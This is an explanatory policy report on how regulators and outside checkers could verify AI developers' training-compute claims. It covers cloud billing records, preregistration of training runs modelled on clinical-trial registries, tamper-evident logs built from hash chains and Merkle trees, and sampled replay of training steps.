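Cloud companies know more, because many developers rent chips from them. Their billing records show how many chips each customer used, for how long and with what network. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records to identify likely large training runs and estimate their size. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months is evidence of such a run. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and a typical utilization then gives a rough ceiling on the computation the run used. The figure is a ceiling because the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

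A developer could get round this by splitting its work between several cloud companies. Records from a cloud company in the same corporate group as the developer are also hardly independent. European regulators have a legal problem too, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof. An honest developer would lose little by doing this. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, and an employee who knows the real chip-hours could expose a fraud that the calculations missed.

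### Inferring compute from performance

Erben and colleagues' last cross-check requires only the model from the developer. Within one family of training methods, performance improves fairly regularly with more compute, so a checker could estimate the compute used from a model's measured performance. Epoch AI has done this for models whose developers publish no figures. It lists Claude 3 Opus, for example, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and marks the estimate as low-precision and "imputed from benchmark scores".

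The calculation depends on how efficiently the developer trained:

training compute = compute that older methods would have needed ÷ gain in efficiency

If methods have become three times as efficient since the checker's reference models came out, and the checker doesn't know it, the estimate will be three times too high. The error grows as methods improve, and developers keep their best methods secret.

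DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, shows how large the error can be. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that it performed as well as Llama or better. A checker who used Llama as the reference would have estimated DeepSeek's compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, over eleven times the parameter-based figure. That gap exceeds Erben and colleagues' limit of ten, so an honest report would have looked false.

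A checker can't fix this with a single correction factor. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient, so a checker who measured the gain on a small model would miss most of it. Reinforcement learning is another complication. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

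Reviewers can still use performance to choose which models to examine more closely. But it is poor evidence that a developer has understated its compute, because a better method would produce the same performance.

### Anthropic's statement about Claude

Kaplan stated on 4 December that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with at most 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates had typically been too high, explaining that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. The figure matters legally because California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in their laws on frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

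One of the estimates that now looks too high came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, relying partly on what Anthropic charges for using them. Replying to backslashN after the announcement, Nesov revised several assumptions:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
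| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chip utilization | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Compute by the parameter-based method | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The last row follows from the first two. Both versions are reasonable, but they differ by a factor of four. Nesov changed the inputs because of Anthropic's statement, so the new estimate isn't independent support for that statement.

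Willison quotes an earlier correction, in which the academic Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The two claims are consistent, because $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilization.

Estimates for the largest Claude models may still be right. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Mythos, the powerful model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, assuming 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40 per cent utilization. That is the compute Anthropic could have used, which may be far more than it did use. But Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Nesov points out that Mythos and its relatives could be among the exceptions.

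Total spending doesn't help much either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. At the same prices as before, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, less than 2 per cent of that total. The rest could have paid for experiments, customers' use of existing models, or much larger runs.

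Anthropic seems unlikely to be understating its compute to avoid the state laws, since 机器之心 reports that the company has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. The statement is believable, but outsiders cannot check it. It names no models and gives no figures for weights, tokens or chip-hours, so neither formula can be applied. Even proof that one Claude model had used 10²⁷ FLOP would not refute a claim about "most" of them. A table listing each model's compute and chip-hours would be much easier to test. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its internal risk assessors have, and these evaluators could compare such a table with the company's own chip records.

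## Registering a run before it starts

Comparing published figures works only for runs that developers choose to describe, and they usually do so after they know the result. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. If many teams test a useless drug, a few will find a benefit by chance, and doctors who see only those teams' papers will prescribe it.

A single team can produce the same effect by measuring many outcomes. A heart trial might track deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the drug doesn't reduce deaths but blood pressure happens to look better, the team can write its paper as though the trial had been designed to study blood pressure.

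Registration makes both problems visible, because the public entry names the primary outcome (the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked) in advance. Anyone can then notice a trial that never reported its results, or a paper whose primary outcome differs from the registered one.

### How medicine made registration compulsory

The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few sponsors had to use it until journal editors began to require registration. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if the team had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September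 to register. An entry had to give the treatment and what the team would compare it with, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients, the key dates and the source of funding.

The editors expected sponsors to complain that registration would show their plans to competitors, and argued that greater public confidence would make up for this. Sponsors complied, though they did complain. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the rule, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and more than 40,000 by April 2007.

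The editors had no legal power, but they had leverage over medical researchers, who need to publish in journals. AI developers mostly announce their models on their own websites, so a similar rule from journals would have little effect on them, and a law would have more. The US Congress passed such a law for medicine, *FDAAA Title VIII-Public Law 110-85* (2007), which requires sponsors of most drug and device trials after the earliest phase to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also post results, normally within a year of completion, including a table of values for every primary and secondary outcome.

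### Fewer successes after registration

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's 2015 paper, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, and none of the earlier teams had.

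Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in placebo use, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But they had only 55 trials and do not claim that registration caused the fall.

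Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if the entry came before publication, even if it came long after the first patient enrolled. The registry opened in 2000, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. By the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before then, so those teams cannot have registered their outcomes at the outset. A late entry can still prevent a switch if the team files it before seeing the results, but it gives weaker protection than registering at the start.

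Eight per cent is also low compared with very large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall in heart trials, but nobody can say how much.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

A team can register one primary outcome and publish another, and someone has to read both documents to notice. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the protocol or registry entry that each team had written before its trial began.

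Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had discrepancies that broke a reporting standard all five journals had endorsed. That figure overstates the problem, because trials had about 12 secondary outcomes on average and omitting one was enough to count. But 13 trials left out a primary outcome altogether. The papers also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

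Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both had adopted the 2005 registration rule. Some editors said they used their own judgement about which outcomes a paper should report.

Missing results are easier to detect, since a computer can compare a deadline with today's date. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Sponsors had reported 41 per cent on time and 64 per cent at all, and compliance was not improving. The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law very likely covers. Companies often do better than universities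 and hospitals. In France, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), registries had results within three years for 69 per cent of private-sector trials completed in 2021 and 21 per cent of public-sector ones.

DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor record to weak enforcement, and the numbers support this explanation. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings from the FDA since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the list of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more notices in October.

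People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner accuses companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold think most failures are lapses, in which someone misses a deadline, the person in charge leaves, or the company closes and nobody takes over the job. Fines would help against deliberate suppression, but for lapses it would help more if every entry named a person responsible for completing it, and a successor.

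A registry of AI training runs needs someone whose job is to compare the entries with the reports. In medicine, outsiders do much of this work. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* tracks overdue trials because, according to the institute, the FDA does not do so publicly. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to assess each trial. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025, so at seven hours each, one person could compare all of their entries and reports in about 15 working weeks. Training runs are more complicated than most trials and would probably take longer to check, but checking them would still cost very little compared with a single large run.

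### What an entry for a training run should contain

A useful entry would fix every detail that a developer might otherwise adjust after seeing the results. The table shows an example entry for an invented run that tests a new data mixture, B, against an old one, A.

| Field | Example entry | What a checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a general-purpose base model on mixture B | The claims the developer makes at release |
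| Planned compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 10 per cent; 8.4 million H100-hours | Final compute by both counting methods, and chip records |
| Data | Hash of a list of every training file; hash of a list of excluded websites | The files the run used |
| Settings | 100 billion active weights; 20 trillion tokens; hashes of the code and the initial weights | The code and settings in the training log |
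| Primary measure | Share of problems solved at the first attempt on one named coding test, using the final checkpoint | The headline score in the announcement |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 20 trillion tokens; if the loss diverges, go back to the last good checkpoint and record it | The length of the run and its restarts |
| Planned comparisons | Five pairs of small runs, A against B, with different random starting weights; report all ten | The number of runs reported |

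The primary measure needs the most care, because developers have many scores to choose from. An engineer might give a model thirty tests, and can run each with different instructions, with one attempt or many, and on any of the last several checkpoints. Registering only "coding ability" would leave all of those choices open, so the developer should specify the test and its version, the instructions, the number of attempts and the checkpoint. The developer can still publish the other scores, but readers will know which one it chose in advance.

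Stopping rules matter because a developer that keeps looking at the results can stop at a lucky moment. Suppose it compares two equally good mixtures on a growing set of test questions, checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it finds one. Each check alone has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, but the chance of getting one at any of the five checks is about 14 per cent.

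The planned comparisons are meant to support the causal claim that B is better than A, though the ten small runs can show this only at their own scale. If the developer registers five pairs and reports three, a checker should ask about the other two.

### Keeping the entry secret until later

A developer would not want rivals to read this entry during the run. It could publish only a commitment to the entry, somewhere it can't backdate, and reveal the entry at release.

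It is better to hash each field separately, with its own random string to prevent guessing. The developer can then prove what it promised about excluded websites without revealing the design of its network.

Hashes still allow selective publication in two ways. A developer could publish three hashes for the same run, each of an entry with a different primary measure, and later reveal only the entry that made the model look best. Or it could publish one hash and never reveal the entry if the run went badly.

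A registry could close both loopholes with routine administration. It would accept one entry per run, give each entry a public number, set a date by which the developer must open it, and list overdue entries. Someone outside the developer would still have to confirm that each large run had an entry, for example by comparing the registry with cloud companies' records.

The US trial law already contains a version of delayed disclosure. The sponsor of a trial of a new medical device files the entry at the usual time, but the registry publishes it only after regulators have cleared or approved the device. The government holds the full entry from the start, so the sponsor can't lose it or swap it for another. But the public may never see the entry for a device that fails. A registry for training runs should set a fixed date for disclosure, whatever happens to the model.

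### Notification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already requires something like part of a registration. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must include evidence, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

The difficulty lies in deciding when a developer "knows". Erben and colleagues identify six points at which it could notify:

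| Point | Usual timing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Compute is very uncertain |
| 2. Designing the network | 1–3 months before | Compute is still quite uncertain |
| 3. Small runs to predict how the large one will go | 2–6 weeks before | The method may still change |
| 4. Committing the resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Regulators have little time to prepare |
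| 5. Starting the run | Day of the start | Late for prevention |
| 6. Finishing the run | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Too late for prevention |

They prefer the fourth point. By then the developer has finished its small runs, settled the configuration and reserved the chips, so it can estimate compute with high confidence, but it has not yet spent most of the money. A notice at the first point would often concern a model that nobody ends up building. A notice at the sixth would give the exact compute, but the regulator could no longer influence the run.

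Notice could legally arrive after training has begun. Erben and colleagues place the fourth point no more than two weeks before training in their table, but three to four weeks before in their summary. If a developer commits its chips one week before the start and uses the full two weeks the law allows, the notice will arrive a week into the run. A regulator that wants notice before training begins would need to say so in its guidance.

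Erben and colleagues recommend that the first notice include the number and type of chips, the expected utilization, the number format, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the assumptions behind the compute estimate. The developer would send more detail when training ends and again when the model is final. The regulator could then compare the plan with the outcome. If a developer announced 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in advance and later reported 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, the regulator would have good reason to ask what had changed.

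A notice like this covers the compute and some of the settings that a full registration would include. It doesn't commit the developer to a dataset, a primary measure or a set of comparisons, so it would do little to expose a switched benchmark. Erben and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which regulators ask developers to predict the model's test results before full training begins. They see this as a way to check whether developers understand what they are building. It would also leave a dated record of which tests the developer thought important.

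### Preregistration in machine learning

Voluntary preregistration can go further than the law requires. In its strictest form, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the work begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) is a registered report on a reanalysis of drug trials. A 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tried a similar arrangement in which reviewers judged proposals before researchers ran the experiments.

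Contributors to Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, routinely describe an experiment in a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before they run it. Other people can criticise the plan, read the code and follow the results as they come in, and failed experiments stay on the record alongside successful ones. Marin publishes its methods anyway, so it gives up little by announcing them early. A company that competes on its methods would give up much more, and would need to use commitments to register its runs in advance.

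### Plans that change during the run

Engineers rarely follow the plan for a large run to the end. Meta changed the data mixture several times while training Llama 3.1 405B. If registration banned changes to the plan, developers would either refuse to register or write plans too vague to violate.

Medical researchers may change a registered plan if they declare the change. Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the switch, since there are often good reasons for switching. Some editors apparently did not realise that the standard permitted this. Siebert and colleagues list their departures from their own plan, including accepting data after their one-year deadline. A developer could do the same by filing a dated amendment that states the training step at which the change took effect, the reason for it, and which results the engineers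 had already seen.

The last item determines how much weight an amendment deserves. For their reanalysis of trials, Siebert and colleagues had to choose which version of each protocol to follow. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so a change made before the team unlocks the data can't be a response to the results. Siebert and colleagues therefore used the last version from before the team unlocked the data for double-blind trials, and the first version for the others.

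Most training runs resemble the second kind of trial, because engineers watch the loss and the test scores throughout. A checker assessing a performance claim should therefore normally hold the developer to its original primary measure. A developer that wants more freedom could keep one test sealed until training ends, perhaps with an outside group. The sealed test would give a fair score even if the developer changed anything else about the run in response to what it saw.

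### Training without a clear start or end

Some developers may stop training models in separate runs and instead keep updating one model indefinitely. Registration could then no longer be tied to the start of a run. For legal notification, Erben and colleagues suggest using the moment when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the compute threshold within a set period. If one company continues training another company's model, Erben and colleagues would add together the compute from both companies' training and expect a notice once the total seems reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

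The same approach could work for registration, with an entry for each period instead of each run. For example, every three months the developer would register the starting checkpoint, the compute and data it planned to add, and the measures it would report at the end. Each entry would start from the checkpoint that closed the previous one, so any gap between entries would be visible. The developer would record changes within the period as amendments, as usual. It might also have to file an entry before any unusually large addition, since otherwise it could fit a major training effort between two deadlines.

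### Many small runs and one reported result

Before a large run, developers test ideas on many small ones. Suppose a team tests 20 data mixtures that are equally good, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above its true level on average. If the team reports only that run, it will announce an improvement that doesn't exist, even though every number in its report is correct.

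The journal editors' original registration rule exempted phase I trials, the smallest in medicine, which mainly test whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it. By 2007 the editors had changed their minds, because early trials can guide later research and reveal dangers. Laine and colleagues announced that the rule would cover phase I trials that began enrolling from July 2008. The US law still exempts phase I trials.

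Writing a full entry for each of thousands of small runs would waste time. The software that assigns jobs to chips already has each run's start time, number of chips and settings file. It could automatically add these details to a list, and the developer could publish a hash of the list every week. A checker could later use the list to find out how many mixtures the team had tried, without relying on an account that someone wrote with the result in mind.

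Even a complete list doesn't correct the inflated score. To correct it, the team has to treat the 20 runs as a search and test the winner again. It registers one new comparison between the winning mixture and the old one, with fresh random starting weights and a fixed number of runs, and reports the result whatever it is. If the mixtures are equally good, the 1.9 points will disappear on average. At small scale the second test takes little compute, so a developer that claims an improvement from a search has no good reason to omit it.

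## Keeping a training log that cannot be quietly changed

A registry entry records what a developer planned. To find out what happened, a checker needs a training log, the ordered record of data, settings, checkpoints and events in the run. In clinical trials, staff who correct a paper record must keep the old value legible, then date and initial the change. But a training log is stored in computer files, which anyone with access can overwrite without a trace, so developers need another way to make changes visible.

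### What the log must contain

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes a minimal log as part of a proposal for a public trust that would license training data. Each entry holds the weights at a checkpoint, a list of the data used to reach it, and auxiliary information such as the optimizer's state. That state matters because Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set how far the weight moves. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch will take different steps if their averages differ.

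In practice a checker needs much more:

| Item | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Code and software versions | Another version of a library can give different results |
| Settings, with the step of every change | The checker would test the planned settings instead of the real ones |
| The exact text of every batch, in order | Nobody can tell which text trained the model |
| Random seeds | The checker can't recreate the starting weights or the shuffling |
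| Checkpoints with optimizer state | The checker has no point from which to resume |
| Restarts, and the chips in use | A fault on resuming looks like ordinary training |
| Rollbacks and abandoned branches | The developer's compute total may be too low |
| Skipped batches and updates | The log lists text that never affected the weights |
| Every evaluation run | The developer can report only its best score |
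| Merging of checkpoints, and the released file | Nobody can trace the released model to the run |

The last row matters for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta made the final pretrained model by averaging several checkpoints from the end of pretraining, so no single training step produced its weights.

### A hash chain for four steps

Suppose a run has only four steps. After each one, the software writes an entry with the batch, the settings and a hash of the new weights. It then hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

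h₁ = hash(entry 1)

h₂ = hash(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = hash(entry 3, h₂)

h₄ = hash(entry 4, h₃)

The developer publishes h₄. Later it learns that batch 2 contained benchmark questions, and replaces the batch in its log with harmless text. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 7c1e | 03fa | b96d | 52e8 |
| Log with batch 2 replaced | 7c1e | e470 | 1a2c | 9d35 |

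A checker who recomputes the chain gets 9d35 instead of the published 52e8, which proves that someone changed the log. If the developer had published all four hashes, the first mismatch would also show that step 2 was changed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a chain for language models, in which each entry contains the batch's document numbers, the test scores and a hash of the new weights.

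A chain is inconvenient when the developer wants to reveal only one batch. To connect batch 2 to h₄, the developer would also have to reveal entries 3 and 4. In a run of a million steps, that could mean revealing most of the training data.

### A Merkle tree for the same four steps

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. The developer first hashes each batch with its own random string to get a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. Then it computes:

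b₁ = hash(a₁, a₂)

b₂ = hash(a₃, a₄)

root = hash(b₁, b₂)

It publishes only the root. To show that batch 3 is in the log, it gives the checker batch 3, its random string, a₄ and b₁. The checker computes a₃ from the batch and its random string, then b₂ from a₃ and a₄, then the root from b₁ and b₂. If the result matches the published root, batch 3 is in the log, and the checker has learned nothing about the text of the other three batches.

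The method scales well. A tree over the 1.15 million steps of the Llama run has 21 levels, so the developer would have to supply at most 21 hashes (672 bytes) with the batch. The software can also combine the two structures by building a tree for each hour of training and linking the roots in a chain. Developers can build trees over a model's weights too. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) gives each named block of weights its own branch, so a mismatch shows which part of the model changed.

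Proving that a passage is absent would still require revealing every batch. Liu and Sharma avoid this by also logging a short hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length. A checker can hash a passage from a benchmark and search the log for a match without seeing the training text. But anyone with the log could test for a copyrighted book the same way, which some developers would rather prevent.

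### How much storage a log needs

Storing a hash for every step of the Llama run takes only about 37 megabytes. Storing the text is also manageable, since 15.6 trillion tokens at four bytes each fill about 62 terabytes.

Checkpoints are much larger. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take 810 gigabytes. Adam's two averages usually take four bytes each, which adds 3.24 terabytes. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes using these formats for Meta's earlier language model, OPT-175B. With them, a full checkpoint for the Llama run would take about 4.05 terabytes, five times as much as the weights alone. Some training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, which would add 1.6 terabytes.

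| Interval between checkpoints | Number saved | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1,150 | 0.93 petabytes | 4.7 petabytes |
| 100 steps | 11,500 | 9.3 petabytes | 47 petabytes |
| 1 step | 1.15 million | 930 petabytes | 4,700 petabytes |

Meta's storage system for Llama 3 held 240 petabytes. Saving a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have filled about 2 per cent of it, and saving one every 100 steps would have filled about a fifth. Saving one every step would have needed nearly twenty such systems. Longer intervals take less storage, but a checker then has to repeat more steps to get from one checkpoint to the next.

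Developers can save space by deleting most checkpoints after hashing them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes, unless the developer can recreate older ones exactly from occasional full checkpoints. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over a batch of checkpoints. A public random number generated afterward selects which segments of the run to keep for checking, and the developer deletes the rest. This works well for routine checks, but if someone becomes suspicious of a particular step a year later, its checkpoint will probably be gone and can't be recovered from its hash.

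### What published logs look like

Research papers usually describe training runs as much tidier than they were. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) attributes this partly to "rosy retrospection" and notes that reports omit the late-night debugging and the loss spikes.

Meta released the logbook for OPT-175B in 2022. Over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. They also tried a different optimizer, but training stopped making progress, so they switched back. Zhang and colleagues published the learning rates they used, which look quite different from the smooth schedule they had planned. A checker who had only the plan would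 wrongly conclude that the log was false.

Meta reported 466 interruptions for Llama 3, or nearly nine a day. Only three needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. The log therefore has to be automatic too, because engineers can't be relied on to record events they may never have noticed. Some planned stops were for changes to the settings or the dataset, which matter far more to a checker than a broken cable does.

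Some runs go more smoothly. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes one uninterrupted stretch of 288 hours. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports no loss spikes over 17 trillion tokens, but the team still increased the batch size and switched data mixtures partway through.

Marin, an open project that announces its experiments in advance, has published an unusually candid account of training a model with 32 billion weights. Around step 72,200, engineers added a filter to limit unusually large updates, then accidentally switched it off for several thousand steps. By step 80,000 the loss was so unstable that they tried two fixes. They discarded both, changed the network's design and continued training from the old weights.

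In the final phase, Marin trained on another 1.07 trillion tokens before discovering that the data contained test questions from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The team had already changed its code to remove the file with the questions, but the cluster was still using an older saved copy of the data. Someone reading a log of only the code version might have concluded that the data was clean, but a record of the batches would have revealed the questions. Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the phase with different data. Its official total of 6.4 trillion tokens leaves out the abandoned attempt, which would add about 17 per cent. That total suits a description of the final model, but it understates the compute the project used.

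Accounts written from memory are less reliable than automatic records. Marin wrote its report on an earlier model after the run and acknowledges that the report "may contain minor inaccuracies".

Fully open projects also release checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, one for every 1,000 steps from the start to step 36,000. *SwaFlow* (2026), a family of experimental language models, comes with 386 full training states, the data order and the code. Anyone can resume training from any of these states, although the team did not release every state it saved.

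Even an open release can be hard to trace. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the hashes of OLMo 2 files. According to the OLMo 2 project's description, the main 1B model came from the third of several runs with different data orders, but its hash does not match that run's final checkpoint. There may be an innocent explanation, and a log entry recording how the developers made the released file would settle the question.

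### Faults that the loss does not reveal

A log can be complete and genuine even when the run went wrong. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check training software. In September and October 2026, they tested five newly released models on three software packages and found 61 problems. Thirty-two were silent, meaning training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed a test of whether training was stable and followed its recipe.

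In one case, the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns swapped in some blocks of weights. The blocks were square, so the swap didn't change their dimensions. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell during training. An engineer who checked only whether the loss was falling would have missed the error.

In another case, the optimizer for a model called GLM-5.3-Flash failed to restore its count of completed steps after a restart. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 per cent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 per cent. Wen and colleagues found five silent problems of this kind by comparing the state just before a stop with the state just after reloading. A training log should therefore include a hash of both states.

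These numbers come from new models on software that had only just begun to support them, so they may overstate the risk in a large developer's established code. They still show why an unaltered log doesn't prove that the developer followed the procedure it described. If a checker repeats a step with the same faulty code, the result will match the log. To find the fault, the checker has to calculate separately what the step should have done.

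### Why a developer's own log is not enough

The hash chain exposed the replaced batch only because the developer had already published h₄. If the developer had kept all four hashes private, it could have replaced the batch and recomputed the chain in a fraction of a second. Even publishing hashes as the run proceeds does not prove that the entries are true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that without an independent witness, a developer could invent consistent records of computations that never took place. A developer could also keep a perfect log of one run and never disclose another.

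Liu and Sharma's software makes false records harder to produce. It signs each entry with a key that it uses only once, and sends the entries to an outside verifier during training. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so a developer can't keep trying until a false log happens to pass. Their public system can save its place if the connection drops, which matters because real runs often stop. In tests with a model of 2 billion weights on two chips, the method slowed training by at most 19 per cent. But the signing program runs on the developer's own machines, and the practical version of the method works only if the developer cannot tamper with that program.

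### What outside records add

Timestamps are the cheapest outside record. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer puts Merkle roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and keeps the large files elsewhere. This shows that the records existed by the time the roots were posted. To show that an entry isn't older than claimed, the developer can include in it a public random number released that hour. To fake a log with both safeguards, a developer would have to invent entries at the pace of a real run, before knowing how the model would turn out.

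Cloud companies' records can show whether enough chips were running at the time and, as *Governing Through the Cloud* argues, whether they were training a model or running a finished one. A log of 30 million chip-hours is hard to believe if the cloud company billed for only 10 million. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also compare a hash of the final weights in the log with the model that the developer puts into service. This would catch a developer that logged one model and deployed another, unless it used its own hardware.

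To find runs missing from the log, a checker has to account for all of a developer's chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its owner, chips, hours, code and data, and estimate how much time chips stood idle. Companies would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its logged jobs and idle time add up to only 180 million, the missing 36 million would be enough for the whole Llama run.

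Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. That is 13 million chip-hours for this company, less than half a Llama run, but it would be 130 million for a company with a million chips, enough to hide four Llama runs. Large developers would therefore need more precise accounts or a second source of evidence.

Network records could provide such a log, because chips working on the same large run constantly exchange numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using a cluster's network traffic to check that its owner ran no undeclared jobs. An outsider would have to be sure that the owner had not tampered with the recording equipment, so *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines network taps with physical monitoring and repeated computation. Traffic records cover only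 the clusters that have this equipment, so a checker would still need purchase or billing records to find out whether the developer had others.

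## Repeating a sample of the training steps

A checker can replay part of a training run by loading a saved checkpoint, running the logged steps again and comparing the result with the next checkpoint in the log. This tests whether the logged batches of text really turned one checkpoint into the next, which hashes and billing records can't show. Hashes can show only that nobody has altered the log, and billing records can show only that enough chips were running at the time. Replaying the whole run would cost about as much as the original, so checkers have to replay a sample of the steps, much as monitors of clinical trials compare a sample of database entries with patients' hospital records.

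### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a complete procedure. They had in mind disputes over stolen models, and companies that rent untrusted machines for part of their training, but the procedure also suits a developer's public claims:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
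2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the checker can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
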